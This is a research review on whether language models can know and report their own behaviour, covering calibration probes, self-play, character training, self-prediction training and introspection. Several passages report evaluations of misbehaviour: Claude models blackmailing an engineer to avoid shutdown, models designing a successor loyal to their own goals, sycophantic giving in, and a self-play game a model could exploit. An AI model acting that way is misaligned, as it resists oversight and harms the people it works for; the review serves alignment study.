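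The table shows the ECE of students trained on different labels. The second column gives the average ECE over three other sets of factual questions, and the last column gives the ECE on MMLU, for which Xi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure.

| Confidence label in the training replies | TriviaQA | Other factual questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.085 |
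| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | not given |
| Measured success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.109 |
| Probe score for the reply | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.023 |

These students started from the base version of Qwen3-14B, an earlier stage of the same model. Xi and colleagues also trained the reasoning model itself on the probe-labelled replies, which is self-distillation in the strict sense. The errors were then 0.031 and 0.135, so little of the gain came from the choice of starting point.

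The second row of the table is the closest to plain self-distillation. The student trained on thousands of the model's own replies, including the confidence stated in them, and learned almost nothing about how often it was right. Changing only the confidence numbers made a large difference, while accuracy stayed within a percentage point. Whether self-distillation harms or improves a model's self-assessment therefore depends heavily on whose success the confidence label reflects. A measured success rate or a well-fitted probe score reflects how often the model succeeds without seeing the solution, while an informed teacher's certainty reflects how often a copy succeeds when it can see it.

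On MMLU, labels from the right model's measured success left the student slightly worse calibrated than the original model, even though they estimated the original model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the model's activations. Measured success rates also reflect differences between questions that are absent from the activations. The student can only memorise these differences, which does not help with new questions.

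This kind of calibration doesn't require privileged access. The probe was much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than which of several answers to one question was right, and another model might identify hard questions equally well. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen and Llama models trained to predict correctness on MMLU did about as well on each other's answers as on their own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) also found that probes of a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better overall than probes of another model's. But on questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better for factual knowledge, though not for mathematics. Xi's factual questions are therefore a favourable case. On a set of maths problems, the probe's scores still ranked answers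 usefully but could no longer be read as probabilities.

Neither the probe nor the student could detect errors that the model made consistently. Xi and colleagues asked each MMLU question four times with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

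## Self-play and self-written text about a model's character

Replacing a model's stated confidence with its measured success rate works because somebody counts the successes and writes the number into the training text. Self-play produces similar counts automatically. One copy of the model sets a task, another attempts it, and the training software records how often the attempts succeed.

### What a self-play loop rewards

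In *Absolute Zero*, the environment runs code to check each of the proposer's tasks and compute the correct answer. The solver receives a reward if its answer matches. The proposer receives a separate reward for learnability, meaning how much solving the task is expected to improve the model. Both rewards update the same weights.

The solver learns little from tasks it always or never gets right. A simple way to discourage the proposer from writing such tasks would be to give it a reward of 4p(1−p), where p is the solver's success rate on the task. The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.36 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several methods, including R-Zero, which likewise rewards its question writer when the solver is uncertain.

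To keep earning such a reward, the proposer has to write harder tasks as the solver improves, which requires some information about the model's own ability. But the reward trains only the choice of tasks, and nobody asks the model to state p. The model might not be able to use this information to answer a direct question, as with the large Qwen model whose choices matched its new preferences well before its reports did. The proposer might also earn the reward by following a rule of thumb about how long to make a problem.

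The tasks are also unrepresentative of the model's behaviour. They tend to be ones it fails about half the time, so treating them as typical would underestimate its performance on ordinary questions. Agent0, another method in the comparison, trains the solver towards its own most common answer, so a mistake the solver makes consistently counts as a success. Where no program can check the answer, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a reward model, and the quality of that model's scores limits how good the trained model can become.

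Recent methods collect more detailed evidence. DiagEvo stores the recurring causes of a model's errors and bases new questions on them, in effect keeping a written record of the model's weaknesses. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a proposer explores simulated environments, builds tasks with several steps, and records checkpoints so that the solver earns credit for partial success. Its 30-billion-parameter agent scored 59.67 on AppWorld without human-written tasks, close to the 62.65 achieved by training on them. These scores measure how well the agent does the tasks, and an agent could reach them without knowing its own success rate.

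### A game in which admitting doubt pays

Self-play can reward a model for describing itself accurately if another copy has to rely on the description. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, built such a game from three copies of Gemma 2 9B. One copy passes a factual question to two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search a database of medical abstracts. Each helper decides whether to search, then marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. The first copy sees both replies and chooses a final one. In one example, the question was where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searched and answered "Forges de Pompey", while the other guessed Australia and marked the guess as a hedge. The first copy chose the confident reply.

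All three copies received the same reward, the overlap between the final reply and the correct answer minus a small penalty for each search. The researchers sampled 32 games per question and grouped them by the sequence of actions the copies took. They found the sequence with the best average reward and, if that average passed a threshold, trained the model on the best game that followed it. Averaging makes a lucky guess less likely to enter the training set. They repeated this for three rounds and never labelled a particular hedge as right or wrong.

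A small example shows why hedging can raise a helper's expected reward. Suppose the first helper finds the right answer 70% of the time when it searches, the second 30%, and either is right 20% of the time when it guesses. Searching lowers a helper's own reward by 0.05. If both search and answer confidently, the asking copy must pick one at random, and each helper's expected reward is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. If only the first searches and the second hedges, the expected rewards are 0.65 for the first and 0.70 for the second. The second helper therefore does best by saying that it is guessing.

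After training, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the model alone. They ranked questions by how strongly it preferred answering to hedging, and checked whether the original model did better on the top-ranked questions. On new questions from the two datasets used in training, the trained model's ranking was much better than the original's and slightly worse than the ranking from a model trained directly on labelled answers and hedges. On two other datasets, the three models' rankings differed little in quality.

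The best evidence that the incentive mattered comes from a version in which the asking copy could see which helper sent each reply. The asking copy could then learn which helper to trust on each topic, so it had little need for the hedges. This version also trained the model on its own conversations, but the trained model's hedging was much less accurate.

However, a hedge only tells us about the model's confidence in one answer, and the game concerns what the model knows. No self-play study seems to have tested whether training changes how accurately a model describes its dispositions, such as how often it gives in to pushback.

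The game could be adapted to do this. One copy would answer an MMLU question and state how likely it was to keep its answer if someone objected. A second copy would then argue for a different option. Before that argument, a third copy would see only the statement and bet on whether the first would keep its answer. All three would share a reward if the bet was right. In a control version, the third copy would also see the model's measured rate of giving in, which would make the statement largely unnecessary. Before and after training, the researchers would test the model on subjects absent from the game. They should use pushback written by people, and the forecasts would also have to beat the generic baseline.

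A model could easily exploit such a game by learning never to give in. It could always state that it would keep its answer, and every bet on that statement would win. Its self-reports would be perfectly accurate, even though the training had changed its behaviour and taught it nothing about its earlier tendencies.

### Two ways for a description to become true

The accuracy of a self-report depends on the gap between two rates:

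gap = reported rate − measured rate

so any change in the gap equals the change in the report minus the change in the behaviour. The table shows three ways to correct a model that refuses 30% of certain requests and reports 0%.

| What happened | Reported rate, before → after | Measured rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned about its behaviour | 0% → 30% | 30% → 30% |
| The behaviour moved to fit the description | 0% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
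| Both moved | 0% → 15% | 30% → 15% |

The error falls from 30 percentage points to zero in every case, so reporting only the error would not show which case had occurred. Developers who train a model on text about its character usually want its behaviour to change to match the text.

### A character the model writes for itself

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full method for doing this. The researchers gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

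In the first round of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the constitution in its prompt and instructions to act on it. The small model answered the same questions without the constitution. Training then made the small model more likely to produce GLM's replies and less likely to produce its own.

The small model wrote the text for the second round. It produced 10,000 reflections in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a biography of itself or a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half of them the copies were invited to reflect, and in the other half they were free to do as they liked. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations much more varied than the reflections, which made model collapse less severe.

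The model wrote these reflections, which look like self-knowledge, with the list of character traits in its prompt. The researchers removed the list before training, so the trained copy learned to make the same claims without it. Some requests also invited the model to make things up. One asked for its "personal backstory (lore)", and another asked how its values had changed during training, of which it has no record to consult. A relaxed version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

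Maiya and colleagues chose not to measure the results by asking the models about themselves, because earlier studies had found that such self-reports were only weakly related to how people perceive a model's character. They measured revealed preferences instead. A prompt named two traits out of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then replied to an ordinary user's message, and GLM judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such replies, the researchers gave every trait an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Under the standard formula, the model chooses trait A over trait B with probability

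1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

so a trait with a lead of 200 points wins about 76% of the time.

The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Their behaviour had therefore moved much closer to a common description. This makes self-knowledge harder to demonstrate, since someone who had seen only Qwen's ranking could now predict Llama's fairly well.

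The second round made the character more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 after the first round alone to 0.95 after both for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

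It is unclear whether this gain depended on the model writing the text itself, because the second round added about 8 million tokens of training and was not compared with training on a similar amount of text from another model. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the source of the text in future work. They also warn that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. In this study, GLM both wrote the first round's replies and judged the trait choices.

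### Documents about how AI systems behave

The text need not come from the model or mention it by name. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training data contained about AI. Six other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the added documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. These were news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI system takes or declines a tempting opportunity.

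The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a scenario, and offered it two actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the first results column, but the researchers generated none for scenarios like those in the second.

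| Training data about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model trained on them ended up choosing the harmful action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

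Choosing between two written actions is close to self-prediction, because the model indicates what it would do without doing it. Tice and colleagues say their test measures how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, and they acknowledge that it does not measure whether the model carries out the action. Reading about honest AI systems may have changed only these predictions. This is a real possibility because the steering experiments with risk-taking shifted models' questionnaire answers but did not change their choices.

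In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested actions, although in fictional settings. Their scenarios gave Anthropic's model Claude a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first had Claude write replies to about 10,000 similar scenarios, kept the replies in which it behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This filtered self-distillation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they added instructions about ethics while sampling the replies, then deleted those instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%.

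Claude also wrote questions from users facing ethical dilemmas and drafted advice, which another instance of Claude then rewrote using Anthropic's constitution for the model. Training on 3 million tokens of this text gave a misbehaviour rate near 1%, matching the result of training on about 85 million tokens of the scenarios. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Claude wrote the text in both versions, so most of the effect came from what the constitution added.

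The researchers also trained models on documents that Claude wrote about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. A model without chat training wrote the first set of stories, from a prompt that attributed them to Claude. A large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, so training on descriptions of a character seems to move a model's behaviour towards that character, even in situations the descriptions don't cover.

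Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content rather than merely reciting it. But the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. The trained models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. A model can evidently learn a description of a character called Claude without fully applying it to itself.

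### Measurements that separate the two routes

Researchers would first need to measure both behaviour and self-reports before and after training. Maiya and colleagues have released their models and training data, and much of the behavioural measurement is already done. Someone could ask each model to rank the 150 traits by how well they describe it, and compare this ranking with its Elo scores before and after character training. A higher correlation afterwards would not be conclusive, because the training pushes both rankings towards the same constitution. Traits that the constitution doesn't cover would be more informative. If the model's reports about those traits also became more accurate while its behaviour on them stayed the same, it would have learned something beyond what the constitution describes.

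Kutasov's document experiments produced a series of models that could be used for another test. Their blackmail rates ranged from about 65% down to 19%, although the documents all described the same ideal. Researchers could ask each model how often it would resort to blackmail in such scenarios. If every model answered "never", the models would probably be repeating the documents. Estimates that followed the measured rates would be better evidence of self-knowledge, though a push towards good behaviour could by itself lower both the estimates and the rates.

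A stricter test would use false descriptions. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections. Researchers could train one copy on essays claiming that it never gives in and another on essays claiming that it nearly always does. They would also train both copies on saved replies from the original model to keep the behaviour near 30%. If the copies reported 0% and 90%, their self-reports would come from the essays. If both reports moved towards 30%, the essays could not explain that shift. The researchers would have to measure the behaviour again afterwards, since even training designed to teach accurate self-prediction can change it.

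### When the character holds only in some contexts

When training makes a model's description of itself true by changing its behaviour, the description holds only where the behaviour has changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude.

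Suppose character training lowers a model's rate of giving in from 30% to 5% in ordinary chats but leaves it at 30% when the model works as an agent with tools. If 80% of its work is chat, the overall rate is 10%. If a developer later uses it as an agent half the time, the overall rate rises to 17.5%, even though the model's weights have not changed. A self-report of 5% would be accurate for chats but too low as an overall rate in either case.

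Researchers usually ask for self-reports in a chat, which could hide this error. The new character is most likely to hold in a chat, so the model may answer as that character would. Its description would then look accurate in any behavioural test that also took place in a chat. To find the error, researchers would have to measure the model's behaviour separately in each setting and ask it to predict its behaviour in each one.

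## Training models to predict their own answers

Researchers can ask a model to predict its behaviour and then measure that behaviour. This produces questions about the model with correct answers, which a developer can use to train it. Binder and colleagues call this self-prediction training, and later studies build on their 2024 experiments.

One of their prompts proposes a large price increase and offers two replies: A, which favours it, and B, which calls it unfair to customers. If the model answers B, software checks a property of that reply, here whether it was the more wealth-seeking option, and records "false". In a new conversation, the developer quotes the original prompt, asks the model whether it chose the more wealth-seeking option, and trains it to answer "false".

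In general, let M(s) be the model's reply to a prompt s, f(M(s)) the property of that reply, and q the question about it. Training reduces

−log p( f(M(s)) | q )

which makes the true answer more probable. The label comes from running the model on s, so training pushes a wrong self-prediction towards the right answer. If the developer instead trained the model on its own unaltered answers to q, there would be no such push on average.

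Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the model's reply because a model asked for its whole reply could just respond to the quoted prompt. They also allowed no written reasoning, because a model that could draft its reply first would only have to find the property in the draft.

### A model against an outside predictor

The training data came from six kinds of prompt, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries, and choices about gaining power. The test used six other kinds, including sequences of animals and MMLU questions. In both, the model predicted the same properties of its replies, such as the second character or whether a number was even. A model therefore couldn't succeed by memorising answers, but it only had to predict properties it had practised.

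Training GPT-4o to predict its own answers raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as a predictor that always gives the most common answer. They also refused about half of the questions, often on the grounds that a language model cannot predict its own replies. Refusals counted as wrong, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer at all. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the most common answer on some properties, including the third word of its reply.

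Refusals matter much less when comparing two trained models, because both nearly always answer. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of how Llama 3.1 70B behaves. The records came from the version of Llama already trained on self-prediction, since GPT-4o would have to predict that version. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model had an advantage in predicting itself, so the advantage can't simply reflect which model is more capable. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

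Training on more data did not close the gap between how well a model predicts itself and how well another model predicts it. In a separate test of training-set size, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting the older GPT-4 levelled off at about 36%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

Training also improved some of the models' predictions of how often they would give each answer, although the labels left out these frequencies. Suppose a model asked for the next animal in a sequence says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, but the training label is just "a". Binder and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and compared these frequencies with the probabilities that the model gave to each answer about itself. For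 Llama and the second character of an animal's name, the average difference was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after it. Cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. For some other properties, such as which side Llama takes in an ethical choice, self-prediction had no clear advantage. Predicted rates are closer to dispositions than single predicted answers are, but each rate describes replies to only one prompt.

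In the remaining experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after training it to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about GPT-4o itself. This also altered GPT-4o's replies to prompts outside the new training set. In the paper's illustration, a model that used to continue "France, Japan, Portugal" with Somalia now continues it with China, so the second character of its reply changes from "o" to "h". On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers rebalanced the test prompts so that the new replies were no easier to guess than the old ones.

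This is good evidence that GPT-4o had not memorised a description of itself, because no such description in its training data matched the new replies. But models trained on more than 1,000 of Claude's replies began to lose their ability to predict themselves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspective Coupling* that when models are trained to explain their behaviour, their explanations can also keep up with later changes in it.

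### Long replies and pushback

Most models predicted features of their longer replies no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues asked each model for the name of the main character in a story it would write, whether its film review would be positive, and roughly how many words an explanation would take.

A test of pushback gave a different result. The researchers showed a model its answer to a multiple-choice question and asked whether it would change that answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama trained on its own behaviour was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour predicted Llama's response correctly 76.5% of the time. Both models had learned something true about when Llama gives in, which suggests that they learned it from the records of Llama's behaviour. A related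 test, which asked whether a user's stated opinion had influenced the model's answer, also showed no advantage for a model predicting itself.

Self-prediction training did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broad test of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. A control version of GPT-4o, trained on similar tasks that did not require self-prediction, scored 0.49. The only clear improvement was on a task very similar to the training, predicting the model's next tokens, where the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

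### Computing the reply without writing it

Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful predictions came from self-simulation. For example, a model could be asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount". Its middle layers might compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers would then extract the "u", so that only the "u" appears in the output.

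This would explain why a model has an advantage in predicting its own answers. GPT-4o can carry out the same two steps, but its first step gives the word GPT-4o would write, which is often not the one Llama would. It would also explain how predictions could follow a change in behaviour without new labels. If fine-tuning changes how the model continues a list of countries, it also changes the result of the simulated first step. The matching probabilities are also consistent with this explanation, since a model computes probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just the most likely one.

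The failures with long replies are what we would expect from such a mechanism. A story's main character may depend on dozens of earlier tokens, and the model normally has to write each one before it computes the next. It can't do all of that while producing one token. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models cannot run themselves internally and have to estimate what they would say. Models did poorly on its tests. Some of the errors it describes are simpler, with the model responding to the quoted message instead of predicting its own response.

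The pushback result does not fit as well, because the reply may be a single letter. To simulate that reply, a model would have to compute its response to an objection the user has not yet made, then compare that response with its earlier answer. This is one more step than the two in the Fuji example. A model that could not do this might rely on general patterns, such as a tendency to give in on harder questions, and another model could learn those patterns equally well.

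Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check for a simulated reply, and they leave that to future work on models with open weights. If the models do simulate their replies, the mechanism has little to do with dispositions under Blandfort and Pawar's distinction between simulating the reply to one prompt and predicting behaviour across situations. A developer could ask for a thousand simulated replies and count them, but could instead run the model a thousand times and count the actual replies.

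### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Questions about what would change a reply come closer to testing dispositions, because they concern behaviour in more than one situation. Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark with nine types of question. Some ask whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, how likely a change is, or which of three edits would have the largest effect. Others ask how often a feature would appear in the model's replies, how likely its answer is to be right, or what its full reply would be. The prompts come from sets of mathematics, coding, safety and social-bias questions.

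In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. When asked, GPT-5.5 predicted that the edit would not change its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake.

Another example shows how general knowledge can mislead a model about itself. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a coding problem would call any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92%, reasoning that most solutions would use one of them, `max()`, because this is the usual way to write such code. It did so in only one of five samples. For questions about rates, the score is

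1 − (predicted rate − measured rate)²

which here gives 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. The model's skill is its average score minus that of the dummy predictor, which for rates always gives the average measured rate. Across all nine question types, the best of 18 models had a skill of only 0.147.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning. Software compared each model's answers about itself with its measured behaviour, and training made answers that scored well more likely. An auxiliary model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets, and the researchers ran the target model on each version to see whether its answer changed. None of these datasets appeared in the benchmark.

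Average skill rose in all three models. Models trained on a single type of question often improved on others too, although unevenly. Better formatting may explain some of the increase, since the benchmark treats unreadable answers as completely wrong and the training rewarded readable ones. A harder version of the training used conversations with many turns and asked the model to predict how a judge would score its later behaviour. This improved the benchmark results of Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen's worse.

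Supervised training on the same data, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, worked badly on question types it did not cover, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. Binder and colleagues also used supervised training, and their models improved mainly on the kinds of question they were trained on. Fixed answers may teach a model how to handle one form of question, while reinforcement learning can reward any reasoning that leads to a correct prediction.

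Supervised training can still carry over to new behaviours if the form of the question stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims that a particular edit would change its behaviour in a conversation. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Most of the conversations came from real users.

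The researchers then tested Qwen on a kind of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The prompts were online posts about a personal conflict, with the user's opinion on who was in the wrong added. Before training, Qwen always predicted that it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it had not. The training had not targeted this setting, so Qwen had learned something fairly general about when its answers depend on the prompt. Results were weaker for hints added to MMLU questions, where Qwen predicted a different answer without the hint in 83% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, but also in 53% of those where it had not.

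Claude Opus 4.8 had no training on Qwen's behaviour and saw only the same conversations. It recognised 67% of the opinions that mattered and wrongly identified 12% of the others as mattering. On the wider set of claims about edits, the trained Qwen and Opus were about equally accurate. A capable reader can evidently infer much of this from the text of a conversation.

### Training models to explain their own computations

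In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to what happens inside a model. They used existing research tools to produce correct answers about a target model's computations, then trained either that model or a different one to give those answers.

One task was to describe features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a particular kind of input. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct description might be "city names". The researchers inserted the direction into the explaining model's input as if it were a word and asked what it meant. When the features came from Llama-3.1-8B, a fine-tuned copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The copy also needed much less data, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training features,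 while Qwen reached 35%.

In the second task, an explaining model had to predict how replacing some of a target model's activations would affect the target's answer. For example, while the target processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers substitute activations recorded when it processed "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model then predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. With Qwen as the target, Qwen predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama did so 48.6% of the time and Qwen 41.7%.

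The remaining task tested predictions of ordinary behaviour. The target model answered an MMLU question with a single letter after seeing a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explaining model had to predict the target's answer without the hint. When Qwen was the target, Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, and Llama's were right 58.1% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama was right 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%.

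Li and colleagues conclude that the models use privileged access. Their results suggest that this access might consist of representing concepts in the same way as the target model. On the feature task, the earlier model Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0. The two models' activations are very similar, while Qwen's are almost unrelated to them. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did poorly at first, but improved greatly when the researchers gave it a pretrained layer that translated the smaller model's activations into its own. A model that already shares the target's representations doesn't have to learn this translation, so a close relative has nearly the same advantage as a copy.

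### Privileged access or shared patterns

Other evidence also supports privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that a model's own explanations keep their advantage even over explanations from stronger models. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that the model wrote for itself and the other models didn't see. But the advantage also appears in Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning.

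Critics reply that this kind of advantage may only reflect similarity. Lindsey recounts an argument that models predict similar models better, so a model would be expected to predict itself best because no other model is as similar to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related negative result by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

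These positions are closer than they seem. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but he does not think it shows that models are aware of their own processing. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access but deny that it would count as introspection in their stronger sense, because a model can compute a reply and extract a letter from it without representing anything about its own state.

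*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter comparison, in which a model's report about itself should be more reliable than anything an outsider could obtain with the same amount of computation or less. In one test, a model writes a sentence and then judges whether the sampling temperature was high or low. Other models make the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. Any reader can recognise a garbled sentence as a sign of high temperature, so a correct answer alone is not evidence that the model has access to its internal state.

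The experiments themselves still disagree about whether training gives a model an advantage over another model with the same training data.

| Study | What the models predicted | Did a model predict itself better? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short reply | Yes, by 17 points for Llama and 13 for GPT-4o |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether "Are you sure?" would change an answer | No |
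| Li and colleagues | A one-letter answer with the hint removed | Yes, by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change behaviour in a conversation | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | How likely an edit was to change an answer | In some pairs of models |

The type of control model does not fully explain these differences in results. Li et al. and Karvonen et al. both compared Qwen3-8B with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but only Li et al. found an advantage for the model itself. In Zeng's study, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, perhaps partly because Qwen is the more capable model. However, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting themselves on the same kind of question.

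The prediction task seems to matter more. Li and colleagues asked for a one-letter answer to a question printed in the prompt. Self-simulation suits this task because a model can compute its answer while ignoring the hint. It does not suit the task Karvonen and colleagues set, which was to predict whether an edit would make a certain behaviour much more or less common in whole replies to ordinary requests.

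Results within Li's hint task support this explanation. The advantage was larger when models had to name the new answer than when they only had to say whether it would change: about 7 points compared with 3 when Llama was the target, and about 25 compared with 17 for Qwen. General patterns, such as the difficulty of the question, can help predict whether a hint changes the answer, but predicting which letter a model would choose requires knowledge of that model.

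But this can't be the whole explanation. Binder and colleagues' test of a user's opinion also used one-letter answers and fairly similar hints, and it found no advantage. It differed from Li's test in its models and in asking only for a yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain about the cause. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may take longer to appear when the training covers many behaviours. A model first has to learn general facts about how the target behaves, which another model can learn too, and any private information would help only after that. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims, which may not have been enough. A much larger training set would test the second suggestion, which implies that a model's predictions about itself should eventually become more accurate than another model's.

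## When training changes the behaviour it describes

A larger training set would also change the model more. The same weights produce a model's behaviour and its answers about that behaviour, so teaching the model to report a behaviour can change the behaviour, and the new report is then no longer accurate.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses one set of weights as both an assistant and an observer that predicts the assistant's behaviour, so training the observer can also change the assistant. The observer's labels come from the original assistant. If the assistant drifts during training, the observer may learn to describe how the assistant used to behave.

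### A report that has to fit its own effects

An obvious remedy is to measure the trained model and train again on the new figure. Blandfort and Pawar write one round of such training as

G(M) = fine-tune(M₀, behaviour of M)

where M₀ is the original model and M is the model whose measured behaviour supplies the labels. In the first round, M is M₀ itself. The labels are true of the model that comes out only if M = G(M), which makes M a fixed point of the procedure.

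Suppose, for example, that the model always learns its label exactly, and that training it with a label of r gives it an actual rate of 0.05 + 0.5r. A label of 30% then produces a model that gives in 20% of the time. If the developer goes back to the original model and trains it with a label of 20%, the rate becomes 15%, and a label of 15% gives 12.5%. The gap between label and behaviour halves each round, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, and both approach 10%, where they agree. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the gap would grow by a fifth each round.

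Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in forecasts that affect what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that results from its own use would return the same model. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives a condition for repeated retraining to converge on a single stable point:

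ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the model changes the data, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the training loss. For the example above, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so the process converges. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates stability results like this one to language models retrained on generated text. However, the theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have, so it does not guarantee that retraining a language model on its own record will converge.

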